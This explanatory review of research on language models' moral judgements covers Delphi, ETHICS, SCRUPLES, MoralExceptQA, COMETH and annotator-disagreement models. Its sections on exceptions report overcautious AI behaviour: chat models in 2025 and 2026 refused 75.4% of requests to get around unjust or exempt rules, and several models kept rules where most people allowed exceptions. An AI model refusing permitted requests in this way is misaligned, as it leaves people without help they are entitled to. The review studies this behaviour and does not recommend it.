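| I saw lots of starving people in Nigeria | −7.8 | I saw a young starving child in Nigeria | −10.9 | 96% |

The cup is the least convincing example of an error. The task was to rank how pleasant an event is for the person in it, and someone who calls the cup half empty may well be less happy than someone who calls it half full, even though the amount of liquid is the same. The starving child example is also debatable, because people often react more strongly to one victim than to many.

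The same defence doesn't apply to the money scores. Nobody would rather win $100,000 than $101,101, but the model ranked $100,000 higher with near certainty. Round prize amounts are probably common in pre-training text and $101,101 is rare, so the model may have responded to familiar wording. However, it ranked receiving $10 today above receiving it tomorrow, and tomorrow above next month, as most people would. A model can evidently rank many events sensibly without reliably following the rule that more money is better.

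### Does learning from word distributions limit moral judgement?

More generally, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that such failures are to be expected from the way language models learn. In their view, these models learn meaning from the words that tend to occur together, but morality is pragmatic, meaning that it depends on norms and context that the text leaves unsaid. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" have little in common as sentences, but annotators labelled both as subversion of authority. A model that generalises by similarity of meaning will therefore handle a new situation well only if it has trained on a similar one. The researchers call this the pragmatic dilemma.

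In their first experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on 7,500 examples to sort situations, or rules of thumb about them, into moral foundations. The examples came from Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's training data, and from the Moral Integrity Corpus, which contains prompts to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. For comparison, they trained BERT to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. BERT did almost as well on new reviews as on those it had trained on, but on the moral tasks it did much worse on new examples, even where its training accuracy was close to 100%.

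A network of BERT's size can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels, so high training accuracy doesn't justify Liu and colleagues' inference that the task wasn't too difficult. If annotators often disagree about which foundation applies, a model can fit every training label and still be unable to predict new ones.

They then reduced the moral tasks to two labels, like the film reviews, and increased the training set from 1,000 examples to as many as 210,000. Accuracy kept improving on film reviews, but it barely rose on the Moral Integrity Corpus and did not rise on Social Chemistry. However, the two new moral labels were artificial. For Social Chemistry, one was loyalty and the other combined fairness, care, sanctity and authority. People use "positive" as a category but not "any foundation except loyalty", so the tasks differ in more than whether they concern morality or sentiment.

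The other experiments used two general language models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The researchers fine-tuned them on 10,000 examples to write either a rule of thumb or a judgement, sometimes after naming the moral foundation. They scored the output mainly by how much it overlapped with the human text. Naming the foundation first raised Mistral's word-overlap score for Social Chemistry judgements from 0.230 to 0.464 but lowered Llama3's from 0.440 to 0.411.

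To find out how the models generalised, they compared each new situation x′ with a random sample of training situations. If x is a training situation, y is its judgement and h is the model's internal representation, the similarity score is

S = cos(h(x), h(x′)) × p(y | x)

They split the training examples into high-scoring and low-scoring halves, and checked whether the model gave the high-scoring half's judgements a higher average probability for x′. It did in 97% to nearly 100% of cases. They conclude that the models succeed on new situations by relying on their similarity to familiar ones.

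This test is too easy to pass. If the cosine were the same for every training example, the score would depend only on p(y | x), which tends to be high for common judgements such as "it's bad". A model is likely to give these judgements a high probability for a new situation too, so the result could still be positive. A model that represented moral considerations perfectly would also pass, as long as similar representations led to similar answers, as they do in most networks.

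The last check comes closest to testing the argument. For each new situation, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring training examples and counted how many shared its moral foundation. Naming the foundation during training mostly didn't raise this share, which they took as a sign that the models were still matching surface meaning. But a low share can't show that generalisation has failed, because the share was also low for film reviews, where generalisation was supposed to work. Only about half of the ten examples had the same sentiment as the new review, which is about what random selection would give if the two labels were equally common.

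The argument also has a logical gap, because a network that learns from word distributions can still give the same label to differently worded sentences. A fine-tuned model learns to call both praise for an actor and praise for a plot positive, even though the two may have few words in common. Delphi's accuracy on verdicts also kept rising with more training data, though slowly. The evidence supports the narrower claim that fine-tuned models are less reliable on examples unlike their training data, and the Hard Test results support that claim better than these experiments do.

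*Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same lead researcher, reports a partial remedy. The researchers trained small models on explanations that identify the action, its consequences, the moral foundations involved and the attitude the text takes. A larger model wrote these explanations after seeing the correct answer. This training reportedly improved performance on new examples substantially. If so, the difficulty depends on what the training text spells out and isn't an unavoidable result of learning from text. The researchers used only the 26% of the Moral Integrity Corpus on which all annotators agreed, which removes much of the label noise that may have affected the earlier study.

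### From one subject to another

Cues that work for one subject may fail for another. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on 35,108 tweets about seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests and Hurricane Sandy. The labels were moral foundations rather than verdicts, with each foundation divided into a virtue and a vice.

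The Tomea method measures how much each word contributes to a prediction by comparing the model's output with and without the word, across different combinations of the other words. It then adds up each word's contributions over all the tweets on a subject. The figures below are in standard deviations from the average word.

| Word | Theme | Impact in one subject | Impact in another |
|---|---|---|---|
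| equality | fairness | 21.9 (All Lives Matter) | 27.7 (Black Lives Matter) |
| treason | betrayal | 2.6 (All Lives Matter) | 24.6 (Black Lives Matter) |
| brotherhood | purity | 26.9 (All Lives Matter) | 8.3 (Black Lives Matter) |
| embarrassing | degradation | −0.1 (Hurricane Sandy) | 27.2 (Baltimore protests) |

Some of these differences may be legitimate, since a good reader also interprets "embarrassing" differently in a tweet about a protest than in one about a storm. But the Baltimore collection has only 28 tweets about degradation, and the All Lives Matter collection has 40 about betrayal, so a word's impact could come from a handful of examples.

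Liscio and colleagues also tested each model on the other six subjects. On the hurricane tweets, macro F1 ranged from 37.1% to 72.3%, depending on which subject the model had trained on last. The model trained last on the hate speech tweets, 84% of which have no moral label, scored lowest. That last round of training probably led the model to find moral themes less often.

These scores show more about how the final round of training changes a model than about how well it handles a new subject. Before its final round on one subject, each model had trained on the other six, apparently including the tweets it was later tested on. This would explain why, for all seven subjects, at least one model that finished on a different subject beat the one that finished on the subject itself. On the hurricane tweets, the best model that finished on another subject scored 72.3%, while the hurricane model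 scored 53.9% on tweets held back from its training.

### Rewording a story for a chat model

Chat models handle small changes in wording much better than the examples from BERT would suggest. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from early 2025, taken from the same Reddit forum as the SCRUPLES posts. Newer models have since replaced all four. Another model rewrote each post in several ways, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites agreed that all 100 preserved the central conflict.

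Removing a sentence, altering a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence changed 7.5% of verdicts. But the models' verdicts also varied on 4% to 13% of the original posts when each was judged three times, so most of the 7.5% may be random variation.

Changing the point of view had a larger effect, with two rewrites together changing 24.3% of verdicts. Both removed the forum's usual language. One told the story in the first person and ended with "Am I at fault?", and the other told it in the third person. Grammatical person can't explain all of the changes, because the original posts were already in the first person and the rewrites also differed from them in language and instructions. The researchers had changed the instructions to suit each version, so a fairer test of grammatical person would compare the two rewrites with each other under the same instructions.

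van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added sentences meant to influence the verdict. Models blamed the narrator more after "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", and often also when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong. The sentence about past behaviour is weak evidence that the moral sensitivity is misplaced, since many people would think a pattern of bad behaviour matters.

The instructions made the largest difference. On a sample of 1,200 texts, the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a separate system message, or gave no instructions. Each model reached the same verdict under all three conditions in only 35.7% of cases. This probably exaggerates the instability on typical posts, because the sample gave equal weight to four verdicts, including the rarer ones where everybody or nobody is at fault, and unstable answers were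 most common in ambiguous cases. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to convert into a verdict. Two people doing the same conversion by hand agreed only 66.1% of the time.

### Unrelated stories before the question

A model's answer can also depend on text unrelated to the case. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models stories about crimes or everyday cruelty and deception before asking them standard multiple-choice questions about right and wrong. Each question describes two actions, and the model has to choose the correct pair of verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 49.2% after violent stories, and Mistral-7B's fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. The accuracy of a larger model, Nemotron-49B, hardly changed.

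Here the added text gives no information about the action in the question, so a change in the verdict is harder to defend than one caused by a narrator's confession. But accuracy on single verdicts drops less than the scores do. Taking the square root of GPT-4.1-mini's scores, as with the grouped ETHICS questions, gives a fall from about 77% to 70%.

The main comparison was between models that read a long negative story before the question and models that read nothing, so it doesn't show that the negative content lowered performance. A long neutral story might distract a model too. Length is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because first-person stories lowered performance more than third-person versions with the same content, and stories about mistreating vulnerable people lowered it most on questions about vulnerable people.

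Yu and colleagues found that a few models improved slightly after some stories, but dismissed these gains as unstable decisions that happened to be correct. Some of the smaller losses could also be accidental. Running the test with neutral and cheerful stories of the same length would show how much any preceding story changes the scores, and whether negative stories change them more.

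## Can the models handle exceptions to moral rules?

A model should reverse its verdict when a added detail justifies an exception, but not when the story is merely reworded. For example, shouting in a library is rude, but not if the library is on fire. Delphi handled such details well in a test by its own developers. On a later set of cases about when people may break a rule, it judged nearly every action impermissible, and several chat models from 2025 and 2026 have also strongly favored following the rule.

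### Why exceptions are difficult

No training set can list every exception, because details can combine in too many ways. If a description can include or leave out each of ten details, a single action has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and people might judge any of them differently from the others.

A detail's moral effect also depends on the action. Being ill is a good reason to skip work but a bad reason to visit a newborn. One detail can cancel another. A fire excuses shouting in the library, but not if the person shouting made the fire up. To judge a new combination correctly, a model must have learned something general about which circumstances excuse which actions.

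### Delphi on compound situations

Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by hand, adding context of varying complexity to simple actions. Delphi was 16.1% more accurate on them than GPT-3. When the added context changed people's verdict, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as theirs. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match. Delphi classes actions as good, discretionary or bad, so it can get the direction right but the size wrong, for example by moving an action from good to discretionary when people move it from good to bad.

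In examples from the article, Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as "okay", and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labels throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meat ball as rude. These answers are sensible, but most don't require much understanding of exceptions. For example, a word-count classifier could separate the two reasons for killing a bear by giving "save" and "please" different weights.

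The comparison with GPT-3 also gives Delphi an advantage, because only Delphi had been trained on judgments of actions in context. Like the main Delphi tests, it included no classical classifier, so it can't show how much of the task needs a language model.

### When people let someone break a rule

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents a harder test, MoralExceptQA, with 148 short cases about only three rules. The cases differ slightly in who gains, who loses and whether the action defeats the rule's purpose. They come from psychology studies of US residents. The table gives the share of people who said that breaking the rule was acceptable.

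| Rule | A case most people rejected | A case most people allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | The person's flight leaves in three hours (4.7%) | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar (88.4%) |
| No interfering with property | A stranger offers Hank $100 to break all his neighbour's windows (3.3%) | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by the neighbour's daughter (86.7%) |
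| No cannonballing into the camp pool | A small child jumps in quietly but splashes the art the rule protects (31.7%) | A bee is attacking the child (70.3%) |

The researchers invented the pool rule, so a model is unlikely to have seen exceptions to it in training. They also varied the rule's purpose, which is to protect art from splashes in some cases and an art class from noise in others. A quiet jump with a big splash defeats the first purpose but not the second.

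The verdict most people gave in each case counts as correct, and most people allowed the exception in 58 of the 148 cases. In the next table, F1 is an average over the two verdicts, weighted by how common each is. The last two columns are estimates based on the published accuracy and share of errors in which a model wrongly kept the rule. Most figures are averages over four wordings of the question.

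| Program | F1 | Accuracy | Exceptions allowed | Of these, also allowed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the rule | 46.0 | 60.8% | 0 | 0 |
| BERT-base | 45.3 | 48.9% | 37 | 9 |
| BERT-large | 52.5 | 56.5% | 33 | 13 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.8 | 39.6% | 146 | 57 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 22.1 | 39.2% | 148 | 58 |
| Delphi | 48.5 | 61.3% | 3 | 2 |
| Delphi++ | 58.3 | 62.2% | 28 | 15 |
| GPT-3 | 52.3 | 59.0% | 21 | 9 |
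| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% | 7 | 6 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 41 | 24 |

Random guessing had an F1 of 49.4, so several models did no better than chance. Jin and colleagues report that most models either stuck to the rule or allowed breaking it too freely. This fits four of the eight existing models. Delphi and InstructGPT kept the rule in nearly every case, while RoBERTa and ALBERT allowed nearly every exception. The other four made both kinds of mistake, but more often wrongly kept the rule.

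Delphi's result on the queue cases is surprising after its success with compound situations, because it scores the same as a program that always forbids cutting in line. The two tests may measure different things. A model can correctly become more lenient when someone urgently needs sugar, but still not lenient enough to allow cutting in line. The queue cases, which average about 52 words, are also longer than most of Delphi's training examples.

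Training on more judged examples helped somewhat. Delphi++ had the same training as Delphi, plus about 200,000 more judgements on queries from Delphi's public demo, and its F1 was almost ten points higher. But people agreed with only 15 of the 28 exceptions Delphi++ allowed.

### Breaking the judgement into steps

The best score came from a prompting method called MoralCoT. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 with further training on human feedback. Instead of asking it for a verdict directly, Jin and colleagues asked a series of questions and added each answer to the prompt before asking the next. If t is the description of the case, qᵢ is a question and aᵢ is the model's answer, the prompt at step i is

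t, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ

For the diabetic customer, the questions would cover the purpose of waiting in line, whether ordering first defeats that purpose, and what everyone gains or loses. The last question is whether, given all this, it is OK to break the rule. The steps follow a contractualist account of moral judgement, in which people ask what everyone affected could agree to.

MoralCoT's F1 was 6.2 points higher than that of Delphi++ and 10.5 points higher than that of InstructGPT without the steps. Its accuracy was only 1.7 points higher than InstructGPT's, a difference of two or three cases. The steps made the model much more permissive. By the estimates in the table, it allowed about 34 more exceptions, of which about 18 (53%) were correct. If it had picked the extra exceptions at random, about 37% would have been correct, so it was moderately good at choosing them.

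Most of the improvement came from the queue cases, where F1 rose from 42.4 to 62.1. It rose only from 50.5 to 54.0 on the pool cases and from 70.0 to 70.7 on the property cases, where always keeping the rule scores 70.6. Overall F1 also varied by about five points depending on the wording of the prompt, so the lead over Delphi++ is uncertain.

InstructGPT did worst on the step most important to the theory, which was answering questions about a rule's purpose. Jin and colleagues found that its F1 on these questions was 36.6, below the 41.5 for random guessing. It did better on questions about harm and benefit. Knowing who gains and who loses may be enough to decide many cases about queues, but not a case about a quiet splash at a camp, where the answer depends on why the camp made the rule.

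### Adding written rules to Delphi

Delphi-Hybrid keeps the learned model but checks its verdict against other judgements, some of which come from written rules. Jiang and colleagues built it partly because Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make, such as judging "mass genocide for greater good" to be neutral.

The program works in four steps:

1. It splits the query into a main action and the rest, using grammar and linking words such as "for", "if" and "because". GPT-3 also writes paraphrases of the whole query.
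2. Delphi judges the query, its parts and its paraphrases. Separately, a common-sense model called COMET predicts likely motives and effects, and the program searches these for terms linked to ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Hand-written conditions turn the results into further judgements.
3. The program links pairs of judgements that conflict, such as different verdicts on two paraphrases of the same query.
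4. It chooses which judgements to keep and takes a majority vote among them.

Some exceptions are written into the conditions. For example, if an action involves killing but COMET's predictions point more strongly to protection, one condition gives a neutral judgement instead of a negative one.

Choosing which judgements to keep is a maximum satisfiability problem, or MAX-SAT, in which a program looks for the choice that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Let xᵢ be 1 if the program keeps judgement i and 0 if it drops it. For each conflicting pair, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the program drops at least one of the two and 0 if it keeps both. The program maximises

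Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's judgements of the original query and its paraphrases, and 1 for judgements of the query's parts and judgements from the written rules. The program's score therefore increases when it keeps judgements and when it resolves conflicts.

These are the judgements for the genocide query:

| What the program judged | Source | Verdict | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
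| Mass genocide for greater good | Delphi | neutral | 3 |
| Two paraphrases of the query | Delphi | negative, both | 6 |
| Mass genocide | Delphi | negative | 1 |
| Achieve a greater good | Delphi | positive | 1 |
| Killing, impartiality and overall moral tone, two judgements each | written rules | negative, all six | 6 |

Suppose the neutral verdict conflicts with both paraphrases and all six rule-based judgements, and nothing else conflicts. Keeping everything scores 17 points, all from the judgements. Dropping the neutral verdict loses 3 of those points but gains 8 for resolving the conflicts, for a total of 22. Keeping it and dropping the eight judgements that conflict with it would score only 13. The program therefore drops the neutral verdict, and the remaining judgements are negative by nine to one.

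Nine of the original eleven judgements were already negative, so a simple vote would have produced the same verdict in this case without the optimisation. Delphi also judged both paraphrases negative, which suggests that its mistake depended on the exact wording. Collecting more judgements seems to have mattered more here than the method of reconciling them.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries that people had typed into the demo, and 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid is more accurate overall only when more than about 35% of queries resemble the difficult ones. The researchers chose those queries from topics that were challenging for Delphi, which favours the hybrid because many changes to a model's answers will be improvements when the model is often wrong.

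Another advantage of the hybrid is that someone who disagrees with its verdict can see which judgements led to it and change a rule or a weight. With Delphi alone, the nearest equivalent is to collect more examples and retrain the model.

### Combining human votes, clustering and a language model

Researchers can also use a language model to describe a situation and classical statistics to judge it. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) do this in *Morality is Contextual* with a system called COMETH. They wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions, such as stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone. In total, 101 people, mostly French and Spanish, answered "blame", "neutral" or "support", with about 17 people judging each scenario.

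COMETH groups the scenarios for an action by how people voted. It compares the votes on a scenario, P, with the average votes in an existing group, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P, Q) = Σ P(r) log [P(r) / Q(r)]

where r runs over the three answers. If the smallest divergence is below 0.12, the scenario joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. The program also merges groups that become very similar. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The votes were 17.6% blame, 23.5% neutral and 58.8% support. One group averages 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%, which gives a divergence of about 0.06, so the scenario fits.

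A language model then lists features that distinguish the groups, such as "armed attacker", and marks which ones are present in each scenario. A statistical model learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to predict which group a new scenario belongs to. The predicted group then determines the most likely verdict. This resembles the logistic regression described earlier, except that the inputs are features of the situation instead of words. Because COMETH treats each action separately, "urgent need" can excuse theft without excusing a lie.

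Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the same language models on their own. But the 30% appears to count replies without a usable verdict as wrong, and one of the three models, Llama-8B, often gave such replies. Qwen-80B always gave a valid answer, so its results are easier to interpret. The table shows Qwen-80B's results averaged over the different prompts.

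| Action | Qwen-80B alone | COMETH with Qwen-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did much better on three actions and worse on the other three. Its 14-point average advantage is not a fair measure of the method, because COMETH learned from people's votes on other scenarios for the same action, while the language models received no votes. A model that always gave the most common verdict for each action would have been a useful comparison. The language model that wrote COMETH's features also seems to have first seen all the scenarios in their groups, including those later held back for testing.

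The language model got some features wrong. For "A father steals food to feed his starving children", it marked "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials" as present, though the sentence mentions neither. No choice of feature weights can fully correct for such errors.

On a separate set of 50 scenarios about stealing, the researchers gave standard classifiers the same kind of features. Their own model predicted the correct group 82% of the time, against 54% for a support vector machine, 46% for logistic regression and 40% for a random forest. Their model is also a simple statistical one, so how a classifier uses the features evidently matters, at least with so few examples.

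### Chat models in 2025 and 2026

Further training on human feedback has not made chat models flexible by default. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions that people were more willing to make. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on people's decisions. Training on yes-or-no answers alone brought Gemini closer to people but left GPT-4o almost as rigid as before. Adding people's explanations made GPT-4o much more flexible but did not help Gemini further.

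Newer models have shown a similar tendency when users ask for help getting around a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. The 1,290 test cases include some in which the rule is fair and others in which it is unjust, comes from an illegitimate authority, is unfairly applied or has a justified exception. The researchers used another language model to filter out cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule. Excluding the cases with fair rules, the models refused 75.4% of requests.

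A model can refuse to help someone break a rule without judging that breaking it would be wrong. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve to be followed. Their refusals may therefore reflect training to be cautious about rule-breaking more than an inability to recognise exceptions. The 75.4% figure also combines exceptions to good rules with violations of bad ones, so it does not directly measure how models handle exceptions.

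Models do respond to context when researchers ask them for a judgement or a choice. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how far added details shift models towards an action that breaks a rule. The average shift was statistically significant for 21 of 24 combinations of a rule and a type of detail. For killing, details about consequences produced a shift of 0.101, about twice the 0.047 for emotional details. For cheating, details about consequences produced a shift of only 0.004. These shifts show that models use the details, but testing whether they give them the right weight would require a comparison with people.

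Prompts that set out the moral considerations still seem to help. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested 12 open models with prompts based on value systems and ethical theories. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), these prompts improved both accuracy and coherence. That result covers several collections of moral questions, so the benefit for exceptions alone could be larger or smaller.

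A model can also get the majority verdict right but be far too certain of it. About 30% of people would not let the child jump into the pool to escape the bee, and a good model's probabilities would reflect that disagreement. Jin and colleagues used cross-entropy to measure how well each model's probabilities matched people's answers. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every case an even chance would score 0.69. MoralCoT scored 3.20, the worst of all the models, despite having the highest accuracy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in larger models, whose preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars were almost deterministic, while people's were more graded.

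## Whose judgements do the models learn, and what if people disagree?

If seven people out of ten call an action wrong and three call it acceptable, most datasets record only "wrong". A program trained on that label cannot learn that three people disagreed, or that ten people from another country might have voted the other way. Researchers can address the first problem by keeping all the votes. The second problem depends on whom they ask, and is part of a wider dispute about whether anyone should train programs to give moral verdicts.

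### The best possible score

No program can match every label when people disagree. Suppose 60% of a community would call an action wrong. If five members chosen at random vote on the label, the majority will say "not wrong" about 32% of the time. Even a program that knew the community's views exactly would fail to match those labels.

Lourie and colleagues estimated how well such a program, which they call the oracle, would do on SCRUPLES. For each text, the oracle knows what share of the community would choose each answer, but not how the actual voters answered. The researchers don't know the shares either, so they work backwards from the votes:

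1. They treat the votes on each text as random draws from the community's unknown shares.
2. They assume that the shares vary between texts according to a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of shares is. It has one parameter for each answer, and they choose the parameters that make the recorded votes most probable.
3. For each text, they add the number of votes for each answer to that answer's parameter. This gives a new Dirichlet distribution for the shares on that text.
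4. They average the oracle's score over the likely shares, and then over all the texts.

For example, take a text with two possible verdicts and parameters of 1 and 1, which make every split equally likely before anyone votes. Four people vote "wrong" and one votes "not wrong", so the parameters become 5 and 2. The oracle's expected cross-entropy on this text is

0.8 × (1/5 + 1/6) + 0.2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) ≈ 0.58

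where the sums in brackets are the average values of −log p for the two shares. A program that predicted exactly 80% and 20% would get a better score, 0.50, but only by matching these particular five votes, including whatever was accidental about them.

Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes whose true shares they had set. On data resembling the anecdotes, the estimate came within 0.6% of the oracle's real score. With only three votes per text, the estimate was off by 3.1% for F1 and 1.1% for accuracy and cross-entropy.

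The estimated best possible F1 is slightly higher than human F1 on the paired actions and much higher on the anecdotes. People find it hard to predict how a community would divide, so human performance is too low a target for divisive cases.

On the paired actions, RoBERTa's best F1 closed 93% of the gap between random guessing and people. It reached a cross-entropy of 0.566, which closed only about 65% of the gap between predicting an even split (0.693) and the estimated best score (0.498). So RoBERTa picks the majority's choice almost as well as people do, but it does less well at estimating how large the majority is.

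### An even split or an unsure model

A probability of 50% from an ordinary classifier can mean either that it predicts with high confidence that half of people would say "wrong", or that it predicts nearly everyone would agree but cannot determine on which verdict.

The last step in most neural classifiers, softmax, turns a score zⱼ for each answer into a probability, e^(zⱼ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ). Lourie and colleagues instead use αⱼ = e^(zⱼ) as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The average share for answer j is αⱼ / Σₖ αₖ, the same as the softmax probability. Unlike softmax, the Dirichlet distribution also represents how certain the predicted shares are, and a larger sum of the parameters means more certainty.

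The table compares two possible outputs for a text with two verdicts.

| | Dirichlet(50, 50) | Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people who say "wrong" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that this share is between 40% and 60% | 96% | 13% |
| Chance that at least 90% of people agree | almost 0% | 41% |
| Chance that five voters all agree | 7% | 49% |

The first output means that people are evenly split. The second means that they probably agree, but the model doesn't know in which direction.

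The model learns the difference from the pattern of votes. If Yⱼ people chose answer j, N people voted in total and A is the sum of the parameters, the training penalty is

−log [ Γ(A) / Γ(A + N) × Πⱼ Γ(αⱼ + Yⱼ) / Γ(αⱼ) ]

plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If all five voters say "wrong", the penalty is 3.37 for the first output and 1.40 for the second, so training pushes the model towards the second. A vote of three to two pushes it the other way.

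This only works if several people judge each text. A single vote for "wrong" has a probability of 50% under both outputs, so training on it doesn't favour either. Most of Delphi's training data has this problem. According to Jiang and colleagues, Social Chemistry, its largest source, has 365,000 sets of labels for 292,000 rules of thumb, so at least three-quarters of the rules have only one set.

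Lourie and colleagues compared four ways of training on SCRUPLES to test whether the Dirichlet output improves predictions. The table gives the cross-entropy (lower is better) on the development sets.

| What the model learned from | Anecdotes, BERT | Anecdotes, RoBERTa | Paired actions, BERT | Paired actions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Share of votes for each answer | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
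| Each vote as a separate example | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.598 | 0.570 |
| All votes, with Dirichlet output | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |

Training an ordinary model on the vote shares worked as well as the Dirichlet output, so the improvement seems to come from using all the votes. Treating each vote as a separate example worked less well on the anecdotes, probably because posts with thousands more votes than others dominate the training.

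The differences are small. In the paired actions, every pair has the same number of votes, so training on shares is mathematically equivalent to training on separate votes. BERT's scores under the two methods still differ by 0.004, so a gap of that size can evidently arise by chance.

Cross-entropy also doesn't test the main advantage of the Dirichlet output, because it uses only the average shares and ignores how certain the model is about them. A better test would check whether, among texts with a predicted average near 50%, people divide more evenly when the model is more certain.

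### Detecting disputed cases

A program that can't predict the exact shares might still detect that a case is disputed and give no verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models trained on ETHICS could separate disputed cases from clear ones. The models' AUROC (another name for AUC) ranged from 56% to 69%, where guessing gives 50%. Even at 69%, a model ranks a random clear case as more disputed than a random disputed one almost a third of the time.

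The design of ETHICS probably contributed to this. Its training data included only clear cases, and the training penalty pushed the models towards certainty on every one, so they couldn't easily learn what disagreement looks like.

### Predicting each person's answer

Vote shares still don't show who disagrees with whom. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) trained BERT to predict each annotator's answer separately. It used the same 35,108 tweets that Liscio and colleagues had used to test moral themes across subjects. A pool of 23 trained annotators had labelled the tweets, and most tweets had labels from three or four of them. For each moral foundation, the annotators marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the vice or neither.

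The simpler version of the model adds a personal adjustment to BERT's scores. If lᵢ is the list of three scores for tweet i, the scores for annotator j are

lᵢ + Bⱼ

where Bⱼ is a list of three numbers that the model learns for that person. Someone who often sees betrayal would get a higher number for "vice" in the model for loyalty. This adjustment is the same for every tweet.

In the second version, BERT produces 256 numbers for each tweet, and each annotator has their own weights for turning these into the three scores. The model can then learn that someone is stricter about some kinds of tweet than others. It needs 771 parameters per annotator for each foundation.

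Ordinary BERT had an average macro F1 of 62.6% on the individual labels. The simple adjustment raised this to about 67%, and the personal weights raised it to 72.8%. The gains were largest for purity (56.3% to 72.9%) and authority (57.3% to 71.3%), two of the three foundations on which the annotators agreed least.

Some improvement was likely, because ordinary BERT has to give the same answer for everyone, even when two people disagree about a tweet. But if the disagreements had been random mistakes, knowing who was answering would not have helped. The results therefore support treating disagreement as information instead of noise, as Ren and colleagues do.

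They are weaker evidence that the annotators had different moral views, because one person may simply have used the "purity" label more freely than another. The annotators also labelled different sets of tweets, some with none in common, so a person's identity may partly indicate which tweets they received. The method needs many labels from a person before it can predict their answers. On average, each annotator had labelled about a seventh of the collection.

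### Who supplies the judgements

Keeping every annotator's vote doesn't help if the annotators come from a narrow group. Jiang and colleagues describe the people behind the Norm Bank as mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers assembled the Norm Bank from existing datasets, so they relied on demographic information from the original papers.

The ETHICS annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. For the pleasantness task, Hendrycks and colleagues asked them to rank events from the perspective of a typical person in the US. Those labels therefore reflect what the annotators thought a typical American would prefer, which may differ from what the annotators themselves preferred.

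In a check, annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels on the commonsense scenarios. But Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen scenarios that people were unlikely to dispute, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on harder cases. Some of the 6.1% disagreement could also come from careless answers or misread English. Comparing that rate with the rate for new American annotators would help to separate such errors from differences in moral outlook.

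Delphi's mistakes about customs show the effect of a narrow group more directly. Jiang and colleagues found that it correctly classifies greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it classifies eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. Eating with either hand is unremarkable in the United States, and Delphi seems to have applied that norm to India and Sri Lanka.

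### A test with human rights

Models can also learn prejudices that their annotators share. To test Delphi for these, Jiang and colleagues paired each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right, so they counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error.

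Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements (about 105). When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the answers contradicted only 0.2% (about 15). Many of the original errors may therefore have come from ambiguous wording. Someone could say that people in North Korea don't have a certain right because the government doesn't respect it, and still believe that they ought to have it.

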